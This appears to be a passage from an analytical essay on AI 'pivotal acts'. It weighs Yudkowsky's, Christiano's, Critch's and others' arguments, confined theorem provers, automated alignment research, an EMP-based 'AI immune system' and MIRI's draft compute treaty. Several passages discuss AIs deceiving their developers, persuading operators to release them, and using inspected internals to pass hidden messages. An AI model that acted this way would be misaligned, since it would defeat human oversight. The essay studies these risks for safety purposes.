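So no passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky compares an AI that could perform one to a nuclear reactor core, which engineers must actively keep from melting down. His example at the other extreme is a sponge, which is very safe but won't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

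A pivotal act could still succeed under this argument. Yudkowsky's standard of success is still the low one from the essay's preamble, less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he claims that developers can't meet even that standard just by keeping their AI weak, and that they have to align it.

The second premise is a rather hasty inference from what people haven't done to what they can't do. They might lack money, evidence or political will, and an AI that supplied what was missing would not need to be brilliant. The fourth premise can't hold for every superhuman ability. In a later conversation published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss machines that outdo people at something without threatening anyone. Yudkowsky says that no human can pass as a calculator by reading an arithmetic textbook. He also says that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting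 the shapes of proteins, has no machinery for inventing new concepts or doing anything with them.

So the premise has to be that a pivotal act requires a dangerous kind of ability. Yudkowsky's reason is that developers can safely train a narrow skill only where an AI can easily practise it many times, as in the board game Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself. Developers can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology. An AI that succeeded would have to reason through a task it had never practised, and Yudkowsky asks why it wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

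Critics dispute different premises. Ngo mostly disputes the fourth, because he expects AIs to become very good at research while they are still fairly safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes it too in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which is partly a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He also rejects the first, because he thinks aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any single act that stops everybody else. Soares, who moderated the conversations with Ngo, saw two similar disagreements, one about whether general ability quickly turns an AI from "nonscary" to "scary" and the other about how easily politics or nonscary AI alone could end the acute risk period.

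Even if Yudkowsky is right that there are no pivotal weak acts, some pivotal acts are safer than others. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did that act and not certain other things. A pivotal weak act would be ideal, but an act that needed a moderately dangerous AI would still be better than one that needed an extremely dangerous AI.

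#### What a failed search shows

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues more simply that since nobody has come up with a pivotal weak act, there very likely isn't one.

How much this shows depends on how hard people have looked. Let $\pi$ be the probability someone gave to the existence of a weak act before the search, and $d$ the chance that the search would have found one if it existed. After the search fails, the probability should be

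$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a weaker and safer act exists that would be enough, and then a search fails to find one. Their estimate should fall to 9 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of finding such an act if one existed, but only to 41 percent if that chance was 30 percent.

The public search has been small. *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, lists thirteen posts from November 2021 to August 2025. One of the longer ones is Steven Byrnes's 2022 post on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. Another is about whether creating bacteria that decompose metal would count as a pivotal weak act, though such bacteria sound about as hard to confine as the machines that melt GPUs. A third, about what to do with a pre-order if you live in Russia, seems unrelated to the search. People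 at MIRI have presumably searched harder in private, but the failure to find a weak act is still only moderate evidence that none exists, so the argument has to rest mainly on Yudkowsky's four premises.

### A machine that only proves theorems

Arbital's conversation between Alice and Bob describes the most thoroughly confined AI in this debate. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its makers can give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else. Alice then imagines sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. She also imagines running the AI inside three layers of simulation, not telling it about humans, limiting its answers to a few bits and controlling their timing. Bob still worries that, even if she only asks which of two policies is better for the world, the AI could choose the one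 that leads to a future AI hostile to humanity.

Alice finally proposes an AI that tries to prove a theorem people have chosen beforehand, using Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A checking program reads the proof and reports a 0 or a 1, and nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work. If the checker is sound, the AI can't get it to accept a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms, however clever or hostile the AI is, so it can only choose whether to supply a proof.

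This machine could be far better at mathematics than any human and still be safe, because it has almost no way to affect anything. Unfortunately, that also makes it useless for saving the world, as Bob points out. He gives a rule for such trade-offs earlier in the conversation. An AI that only answers questions is less useful than one that acts in the world, so if it is only 0.01 percent safer, building it isn't worth the loss. More generally, if $s$ is the chance that the makers build the AI safely and $w$ is the chance that a safely built AI then saves the world, they want the largest value of

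$$s \times w.$$

A restriction that raises $s$ from 5 percent to 90 percent makes $s$ eighteen times as large, so the restriction is worth accepting if $w$ falls by less than a factor of eighteen. For the theorem prover, $w$ seems to fall almost to zero.

Yudkowsky would like to be wrong about this. Arbital says that if a reader thinks of a spectacularly clever use for the machine, MIRI will treat it as a high priority. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says that a pivotal act that needed only proofs, which nobody had to explain to humans, would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He imagines aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory. People could then try to build a shallow mind that had memorised an enormous number of patterns from practising proofs and searched through them very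 deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He isn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence rules it out.

Yudkowsky also explained why a prover might be easier to make safe than other powerful AIs. Human mathematicians pursue goals, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and a machine would need some outer framework to direct its search similarly. But that framework might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. He expected a theorem prover to reach a higher level of skill than an AI trained for other work would before becoming able to take over the world. Every task he could think of that was profitable, or would really save the world, seemed much more dangerous.

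#### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

Ngo predicted that shallow methods could do mathematics, as they could Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, and added that "Go has fallen and Math has not".

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI is now overtaking people in mathematics as well. It was close to a real test of Alice's machine, since people had chosen the theorem long before and a computer checked the proof. As Bob would have predicted, the proof left the alignment problem unchanged.

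The proof is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's shallow prover, because Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, a general-purpose AI that also writes software and holds conversations. AI companies have reached this level of mathematics by building general systems, so the proof doesn't show that a narrow one would have been enough. Anyone who wanted the safety of Alice's machine would still have to confine an AI that knows a lot about humans.

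A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have studied since 1859. For a theorem supposed to show that an AI is safe, writing the right statement would take most of the effort.

#### Turning proofs into money

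In *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (April 2022), a LessWrong user called azsantosk tried to find a use for the prover. The plan adapts azsantosk's earlier plan for a question-answering AI, which azsantosk had called stupid so that others would improve it. People would use the AI to earn perhaps more than $100 billion in fields such as finance, materials science and nuclear energy. They would spend the money on an international organisation that watched for dangerous AGI research, persuaded researchers to stop, and built support for a worldwide ban. The organisation might also get governments to restrict some advanced hardware to closely monitored cloud companies.

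The plan avoids Yudkowsky's third premise because the AI only has to prove theorems that are worth money, and never has to stop anyone. To do that, it would need to be good at computer science as well as pure mathematics, and people would have to turn commercial problems into formal ones. According to azsantosk, almost nobody is looking for such problems, because the search takes deep knowledge of both mathematics and another field, and brings little reward until the AI exists.

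One commenter replied that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. They thought a government or somebody very rich was more likely to supply the money than the community was to earn it. Azsantosk agreed, and admitted that one advantage of a rich backer was not having to wait for the AI. Another commenter warned that if the machine earned $100 billion, many people would try to steal or copy it. Azsantosk thought it could be kept in a shielded room with no internet connection, where only a state would be likely to succeed.

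The commenter's point about money seems decisive. Azsantosk puts the annual budgets of two large American intelligence agencies at $10 billion and $15 billion, and notes that one of the richest billionaires could fund them for years. People can therefore already fund a monitoring organisation without an AI, and if it lacks legal authority and the cooperation of governments, $100 billion may not buy them. Azsantosk admits to having thought much less about how to stop the research, the part that would make the plan pivotal.

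### AI that does alignment research

Ngo's candidate is an AI that does alignment research. Yudkowsky considers such an AI more dangerous than one that engineers nanosystems. Ngo accepted, for the sake of argument, that above some level of intelligence an AI has to think in ways that lead it to pursue goals in the real world. But he thought there was probably a lot of room between human intelligence and that level, and that AIs in that range could help solve alignment. He also argued that evolution has done very little to make human brains good at science, and much more to make them good at gaining power over other people, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

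Yudkowsky broadly agreed with this, but objected that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can improve one without getting the other. Ngo asked what they have in common, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anybody. That answer is unsatisfying, because most of the case for the fourth premise depends on what the skills have in common.

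Yudkowsky gave part of an explanation in the later conversation, while trying not to say anything useful to AI developers. He said that inventing nanotechnology involves throwing away the assumptions behind your earlier answers and even questions, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask next. Science, he said, has some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and nobody can do it without all three. Ngo found the nanotechnology example fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get more out of narrow systems. For example, if they lacked enough data from simulations, they could train another narrow system to supply it. Yudkowsky answered that if they didn't have enough examples to train the first system, they wouldn't have enough to train the second one to invent more.

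#### Where narrow training runs out

Ngo also argued that it would be a strange coincidence if AIs without much general intelligence became better at research than someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence but stalled before they matched a great scientist. His reason was that the two people have very similar brains, so the difference between them is small compared with the whole range of possible minds. Yudkowsky suspected that the AIs would stall below both. He said he couldn't completely rule out a machine that did science through ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but that it would greatly surprise him.

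By late 2026, this was much harder to believe of AI in general. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, and by his own account Claude was well ahead of him near the end of the proof. Yudkowsky could reply that mathematics is shallow, as he and Ngo had both suspected, or that systems like Claude now have some of the general intelligence he was worried about. If they do, they are no longer evidence about narrow training, but people are getting useful work out of the kind of mind he considered dangerous, at least at its present strength. Either way, we still don't know whether an AI strong enough to solve alignment would be safe enough to ask.

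#### Checking the work

If such an AI proposed a way to align its successors, people would have to decide whether the proposal was any good, and Yudkowsky doubts that they could. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and certainly overconfident, because checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in virtually every field of research.

Christiano may well be right about that, but easier checking might not be enough. Let $b$ be the share of the AI's proposals that would work, $t$ the chance that reviewers accept one that works, and $f$ the chance that they accept one that doesn't. The share of accepted proposals that work is

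$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}.$$

If one proposal in a hundred works and reviewers accept 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones, about 15 percent of the accepted proposals work. That would be excellent in ordinary research, where a laboratory could try seven ideas and keep the best, but it is a poor basis for switching on an AI that might kill everyone. For nine in ten accepted proposals to work, the reviewers would have to accept only about one bad proposal in a thousand. A hostile AI could also choose flaws that its reviewers tend to miss, which would raise the share of bad proposals they accept. A proof checker accepts almost no invalid formal proofs, but nobody has a similar tool for checking an argument that an AI has the right goals.

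Reviewers could test proposals on weaker AIs first. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often switches between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. He accepts the first but rejects the second. For example, researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they have standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI.

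*AGI Ruin* accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, so the dispute is about how much of what they learn will still apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs can deceive their developers about their goals. Christiano answers that people can study this kind of deception in advance. He argues that they will die anyway if they can't solve it, and that solving it would let them go on to study the remaining problems. He also sees no reason to expect a sudden jump from safe training to dangerous use, since developers can keep training their AIs as intelligence gradually increases.

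#### Speeding up both sides

Christiano also expects AIs to generate research ideas, find faults in them and suggest improvements well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he argues, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Alignment research would then speed up along with AI self-improvement, rather than being left behind as it is in stories where an AI rapidly improves itself.

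If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, however, the same one still finishes first. If alignment needs twenty more years of work and dangerous AGI needs ten, speeding up both tenfold still leaves alignment a year late. To change the order, AI would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as capabilities. Anything AI can't speed up, such as passing a law or building trust between governments, also falls further behind. Christiano writes that AI assistance doesn't make the problem go away. He argues only that faster AI research is not by itself a reason to expect disaster.

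Automated alignment research is a serious candidate for a pivotal act, but it is hard to call it a weak one. It would be pivotal if it solved the alignment problem or greatly improved the odds of solving it. An AI that only helped researchers write experiments faster would be passively safe, but it would be one contribution among many.

### Persuasion and better public reasoning

Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is to release GPT-4 on Twitter to answer everyone with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks this would be cool but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later, or, if someone stopped them, an open-source group from doing it a year later.

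Good arguments might do more than he suggests. In the earlier example, twenty groups each have a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake, so humanity has about a 12 percent chance of survival. If the AI writes posts that persuade ten of the groups to stop, the chance rises to 35 percent.

That calculation treats all the groups alike, but the ones that listen to arguments about safety are probably the ones that were already careful. If ten careful groups each have a 2 percent chance of a fatal mistake and ten careless ones each have an 18 percent chance, the average is still 10 percent, but persuading all the careful groups to stop raises the chance of survival only from 11 percent to 14 percent. Yudkowsky's premise about unwilling rivals matters because persuasion works worst on the groups that most need to be persuaded, and new groups can replace the careful ones that stop.

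A sufficiently persuasive AI could change the careless groups' minds too, but it would no longer be weak, because an AI that can persuade anyone to do anything can also persuade its operators to release it.

Christiano instead suggests that aligned AIs could help by convincingly demonstrating the danger of unaligned ones. For example, people might build a laboratory AI that learns to deceive its trainers, then publish the records. The AI wouldn't need to be eloquent, as long as it did something alarming where experts could watch and repeat the test. This also answers Yudkowsky's question about why people can't do this already, since nobody can demonstrate a behaviour until an AI shows it.

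But evidence only helps if people respond to it. Christiano himself thinks there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk of catastrophe each year. Even with a consensus, he thinks there is a good chance the world's response would be totally unproductive. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and the COVID pandemic made him less confident. So a demonstration could be pivotal, but its makers would have little control over whether it was.

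### Reducing the risk without a single act

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would be hard to achieve. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because the risk can fall substantially without any single act being pivotal.

Besides doing alignment research and demonstrating the danger, he says, aligned AIs could use up the "free energy", or easy gains that nobody has taken yet, on which an unaligned AI might otherwise grow explosively. An unaligned AI that arrived in today's economy might find many profitable jobs that only it could do, and it could spend the proceeds on more computers. If thousands of aligned AIs were already doing those jobs, it would find fewer easy profits and more competition. It might still aim to take over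 the world, but growing fast enough to do so would be much harder.

Whether such help could replace a pivotal act depends on how the danger changes from year to year. If $h_k$ is the chance of a fatal accident in year $k$, the chance of surviving indefinitely is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-h_k).$$

If the risk stays at 10 percent each year, humanity has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten years and no chance of surviving forever. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent. The risk could fall this way without any single decisive act, if alignment methods got a little better each year, governments became a little more alert, and dangerous AIs had fewer opportunities.

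Yudkowsky and Bensinger both expect the yearly risk to start high and rise as more groups become able to build AGI. Bensinger thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of inventing an AGI that can do science as well as humans, and plausibly within three months or a year. In his view, leaving the world unmonitored for even one year after that would run a large risk, and three years would clearly be too long. If the risk starts at 50 percent a year, halving it every year still gives only a 29 percent chance of survival. Gradual improvement therefore works much better if people make most of it before AGI arrives.

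Bensinger's premises may be wrong, and Christiano's picture of AI development suggests that the risk would fall fast. He thinks the scenario in which an AI suddenly overpowers humanity with nanotechnology leaves out everything that would happen earlier. In his view, training selects for AIs that do impressive things, so people would already have seen systems that were only slightly less capable. By the time any AI could build nanotechnology, other AIs would have killed humans in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. If he is right, the main danger would have either passed or killed everyone by the time an AI could melt all the GPUs.

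Christiano also objects to how much power an AI company would need to carry out a pivotal act. A company that could restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky gives humanity such a small chance of survival that ordinary policy work is the better bet even if its chance of success is modest. Christiano admits that a policy success on this scale would be historically unusual, but he still thinks its probability is much higher than Yudkowsky's overall probability of survival.

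Raemon worries that vague plans might not end the acute risk period even when combined, and that worry still applies to Christiano's proposals. Making alignment methods cheap would help with every developer who wants a safe AI, but it would do little about a developer who thinks alignment is silly, unless the aligned AIs were also strong enough to contain whatever that developer built. One alignment researcher prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because it leaves open what form the protection would take. But such a system would have to be capable enough to keep working against every later AI, so the question of how to make a capable AI safe would remain.

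### Why a capable AI is hard to make safe

Bensinger answers that nobody knows how. He wrote his argument after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for one with premises and a conclusion, and he published it without waiting for his colleagues at MIRI to endorse it. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans can.

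Bensinger expects an AI like this to choose outputs that steer the world towards particular results, because scientific work is hard and an AI that didn't concentrate on what mattered would waste most of its effort. Almost any result is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the AI off, so an AI that doesn't value human survival would have a reason to kill everyone if it found an easy and reliable way. He claims that careless developers would build AIs like this by default, and that even the most careful developers in the world would probably fail to avoid it if their AI was capable enough for a pivotal act.

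He goes through several ways to get the ability without the danger:

- Developers could train the AI to stop whenever its thoughts approach a dangerous topic. But topics overlap in any realistic subject, and nobody knows how to specify which ones are dangerous, so the training would probably either cripple the AI or fail catastrophically.
- They could make it try less hard. This tends to make it less useful, and an AI that makes only a mild effort may still build or turn itself into one that doesn't hold back.
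- They could give it no ordinary outputs and read scientific discoveries directly from its internal workings, an idea called microscope AI. If they understood only part of what they saw, the AI might learn which parts they looked at and use them to send messages.

The first of these resembles Yudkowsky's hope for an AI that thinks about nanotechnology and very little else, so Bensinger's doubts apply to MIRI's preferred kind of pivotal act as well as to its critics' proposals. Bensinger says a pivotal act would very likely need substantial breakthroughs in alignment, and that people probably won't make them in time but should put a huge effort into trying.

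Christiano thinks this misjudges what the first systems will look like. He expects them to carry out impressive projects by learning many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback, and combining those skills in large collaborations. These would include many humans at first, with AIs gradually taking over more of the work. No single AI would need to practise building nanotechnology, just as no single engineer learns to build an airliner by trial and error on whole aircraft. If he is right, Yudkowsky's point about the difficulty of practice is much weaker, because the parts are easy to practise even when the whole can't be practised.

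Bensinger doesn't think dividing the work among several systems removes the danger. He argues that the systems can together have a goal that none of them has individually, and that humans who pass information between them may not understand what the whole is doing. If those humans also do physical work on its instructions, it might get them to do things they would reject if they understood.

A large company shows how both of them could be partly right. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer understands the whole plane, yet the company reliably builds planes that fly. Its managers sometimes discover that the company has been doing something none of them would have approved, because each department saw only a harmless piece. Inspectors can catch this when they can read the documents and question the people involved. In a project made up mostly of AIs, inspectors would need to be able to read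 the AIs' documents, question the AIs, and trust their answers.

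## One actor or many

If an AI company's inspectors can't trust what its AIs tell them, the company already has a problem, and the problem is worse if it plans to use those AIs on everyone else. In Yudkowsky's argument, whoever builds AGI first carries out the pivotal act. Christiano worried about how much power this would give a company, and in two posts in 2022 Andrew Critch made a fuller case against leaving the act to one laboratory. He objects to relying on a single company for humanity's whole change of course, especially if the company uses force.

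### What the intention does to a laboratory

Critch's objection is narrower than Arbital's definition. He opposes plans in which a team with an aligned AGI forcibly shuts down all other AGI projects. He counts a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. Hacking into a competitor would count, and so would flooding the media with automated campaigns to get it closed down by law, even if nobody was harmed. His objection doesn't cover uploading fifty researchers to work on alignment.

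Much of the damage he expects would come from planning the act, whether or not it ever happened. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will soon stop wanting to work with them. The feeling of "us against the world" will weaken as the staff grows and people change jobs. When a new employee doubts the plan, colleagues may start to wonder whether the newcomer would betray it. If the team does get a powerful AI, it will feel great pressure to use it before competitors can intervene or defend themselves, and that pressure will make it harder to judge whether the AI is safe.

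Competitors will hear about the plan from people who leave. They may fear for their physical safety, since an operation against their machines could accidentally hurt people nearby. They also have a stronger reason to finish first, because the winner would control the future and apply its own theory of alignment. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would be unnerved by developers who would break the law against a competitor for the greater good, because they might one day walk out with a thumb drive and do the same to their employer.

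These are predictions about how people behave, and Critch has no example of a company that pursued a pivotal act. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such plans, but this also means nobody has observed the effects he describes. The effects are still plausible, and his point about competitors depends only on the ordinary assumption that people who expect an attack will prepare for it.

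### The step that leaves out everyone else

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument for a forcible shutdown. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first group to build it did so safely, another project would probably cause extinction if allowed to continue. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

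Critch accepts the premises with one correction. In the second premise, he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". Somebody still has to stop the other projects, but it no longer follows that the group with the AGI has to do it. Critch expects a company to develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. The company can demonstrate these to neutral, influential people who hadn't believed in them, and those people can help bring in regulation long before anyone is tempted to act alone at the last minute.

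He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He considers disabling machines much better than using explosives or brainwashing the public. But he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build these tools. If they had an AGI carry out the operation, or even just design it, they would add the danger that the AGI was deceiving them to an already frightening operation.

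A defender of pivotal acts argued in another discussion that when a building is on fire, the fire department should put it out first and ask for everyone's views afterwards. The comparison supports Critch's position fairly well, because a fire department is a public body whose powers people agreed to before the fire started. Few people would give the same powers to a private company whose own products create a fire risk.

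John Wentworth doubted that outsiders would help, and pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, even though regulators had plenty of ideas for doing so and scientists had given many alarming demonstrations. Wentworth thinks AI is a harder case because its worst problems are hard to notice, while everybody knows what a plague looks like, and because there is a huge economic incentive to develop AI but not to do gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky also called Critch's emergency tools "obviously impossible in real life" and suggested that Critch get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler.

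One reader replied that governments might see the two dangers differently. A pathogen mostly threatens individuals, but an AI that could plainly overthrow a government threatens the state, and states tend to act when their survival is at stake. Another answered that COVID had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. The lack of a ban is fair evidence that a frightening demonstration isn't enough, but it is only one case. Critch's argument also requires only that governments be more promising than a laboratory acting by force, not that they be reliable.

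### Comparing two unlikely plans

Wentworth's main complaint was that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone but hadn't tried to show that they were as hard as getting every major government to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Wentworth thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

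Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without the intention that has to come before it. He argued that no one can build a project around the act without spreading fear among other laboratories and institutions for years. Wentworth said he understood this and that his point still stood.

Neither of them gave figures, but the earlier model of groups that each risk a fatal mistake shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose that a laboratory has five rivals, each with a chance $p$ of making a fatal mistake, and that the laboratory has a chance $w$ of shutting them all down in time. Leave out the laboratory's own mistakes, which is generous to its plan, since Critch expects the plan to make it rash. Humanity's chance of survival is then

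$$w + (1-w)(1-p)^5.$$

If $p$ is 10 percent and nobody has a plan, humanity's chance is 59 percent. If the laboratory adopts a plan that has a 10 percent chance of working but frightens its rivals into hurrying, doubling $p$ to 20 percent, humanity's chance falls to 39 percent. A joint government plan that frightened nobody and had only a 0.1 percent chance of working would leave it at 59 percent. So the laboratory's plan can be a hundred times more likely to work than the joint plan and still be much worse for humanity.

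The answer is different for a pessimist. If $p$ is 50 percent, humanity has a 3 percent chance of survival without a plan. Even if fear raises $p$ to 60 percent, the laboratory's plan increases that chance to 11 percent. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that Wentworth and Critch could agree about how fear affects laboratories and still disagree about the plan. Fear can do little further harm if humanity is already very unlikely to survive.

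There are also reasons to think $w$ is small. One reader asked what the team would do the day after melting the GPUs. The reader argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy, so its AI would need to be able to defeat their armed forces. The team would then have to keep society from collapsing, either by governing or by persuading existing governments to follow its wishes. The reader doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. Wentworth answered that a pivotal act need not anger governments, since AI propaganda might win them over. The reader thought this was just another way for the team to become a world government. Someone else expected the nearest state to seize any company that revealed it had AGI.

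Wentworth also defended acting without permission on principle. He imagined a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. He thought its inventor should obviously release it, because approval and distribution through the medical system would take at least a decade, and people would be dying of other viruses all that time. But he had asked readers to assume that the virus worked as described. Much of Critch's argument is about the period when nobody can be sure of that, but everybody else knows that a laboratory is working on something to release.

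Scott Alexander looked for a middle position. He agreed that nobody should start a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but thought that a team that found itself able to perform one perhaps should. From having such an AI, the team could infer that rivals were close behind and that existing regulation was too weak, because it had failed to stop them. He wanted well-meaning people to share this norm, because if each of them was happy for any other to act, they would have no need to race.

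He accepted that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but he thought it could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect its judgement to be biased. Critch's description of life inside such a laboratory gives one reason. Another is that, under this norm, the team that acts first will tend to be the most confident one. If five teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is ready, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them goes ahead by mistake.

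### The AI immune system

Critch's second post describes how humanity could change course without assigning the task to any particular actor. He distinguishes a pivotal outcome, the state of the world that makes the difference, from the way people reach it. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. The system also includes a network of non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics, to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents.

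If one institution imposed all this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each did part of it, some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory, Critch would call it a pivotal process, even if the machines were the same in both cases. He asks readers to assume that the system would be pivotal, because he only wants to discuss how people might bring it about.

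Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, but draws the opposite lesson. If a single actor would need a dangerous AI to produce the outcome, he would rather it not be produced by a single actor. He thinks a process involving many actors is safer because it can happen piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier in some respects, because it doesn't keep alarming everyone else and doesn't require filling a laboratory with people who think like "villains". Wentworth used that word in advising people to see themselves as villains, because heroes in fiction do stupid things to stay heroic, such as refusing to sacrifice one bystander to save ten. Critch admits that a process involves many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

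Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild because Critch had left out the frightening parts. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would inflict on countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about such things. He thought nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

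Other readers soon noticed the same vagueness. One who knew a lot about computer security thought that a non-nuclear pulse emitter probably still needed an explosive charge, which would make it something like a missile, and a false alarm would launch it. If the emitters were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, the system would be firing into another country. The same reader explained that engineers can already make simple single-purpose systems, such as those in satellites, extremely hard to hack. But another reader pointed out that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be simple. It would have to take in data from everywhere and accept frequent updates, and a clever AI could attack it through either.

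Yudkowsky's reply weakens the example more than the idea. It shows that the immune system needs coercion somewhere, and that Critch hadn't said where, but not that the coercion would be equally dangerous whoever controlled it. Dozens of governments that each control the emitters on their own soil can refuse an order, and a laboratory's nanomachines presumably can't. But a government can also refuse to install emitters, and careless developers might then move to that country.

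One commenter responded to the exchange by describing a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited ability of either kind could change the world without the other. Nobody has that, so any realistic plan needs some of both, and having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch liked this as an improvement on treating the choice as either-or. Melting all GPUs is close to the purely technical end, and the immune system is somewhere in the middle. Members of MIRI have since worked out a proposal close to the political end.

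### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It is much less vague than the immune system. Its limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model:

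| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring needed |

DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the upper limit would have prohibited a model already available for download in January 2025. The coalition would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At a third of their theoretical speed, they would reach the lower limit in about eleven days and the upper one in about three years. A small laboratory could therefore train a modest model without telling anybody, but would need years to train a prohibited one.

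To enforce this, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informers and surprise inspections. New chips should be easier to track because they come from so few places. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report what they were doing.

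The agreement also restricts research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the lower limit would match what a run at the upper limit can do today, so the lower limit would allow the abilities that the upper limit was meant to prevent. The paper calls the restriction regrettable, but notes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

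#### Act, delay or borderline case

World government with monitoring is a borderline case on Arbital because its effect depends on what the monitors look for and how long the monitoring lasts. The agreement specifies what they look for. It is also an open-ended delay, meant to last until it is no longer needed, possibly for decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

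The agreement does well on most of the earlier tests. By default, several groups race to build superintelligence, and the agreement would stop them directly. Strategy would change completely, because alignment researchers would no longer be working to a deadline. How long the agreement would last is uncertain. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty years. At 2 percent a year, the chance would be 67 percent. According to the paper, a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough. So the agreement would be pivotal if it lasted until researchers had met its conditions. If it collapsed earlier, it would be a delay, and its value would depend on what they had learned by then.

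How many countries a pause covers matters as much as how long it lasts. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and they expect most to do so once the United States and China have.

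Yudkowsky's questions to Critch also apply to MIRI's draft agreement. A country that refused to join would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. After that, members could use unspecified "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. The draft is more explicit about surveillance than about force. It would also have fewer decision-makers than a treaty of many nations suggests, because its governing council would begin with two members. MIRI admits that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but replies that without an agreement, between one and ten people would probably control an aligned superintelligence.

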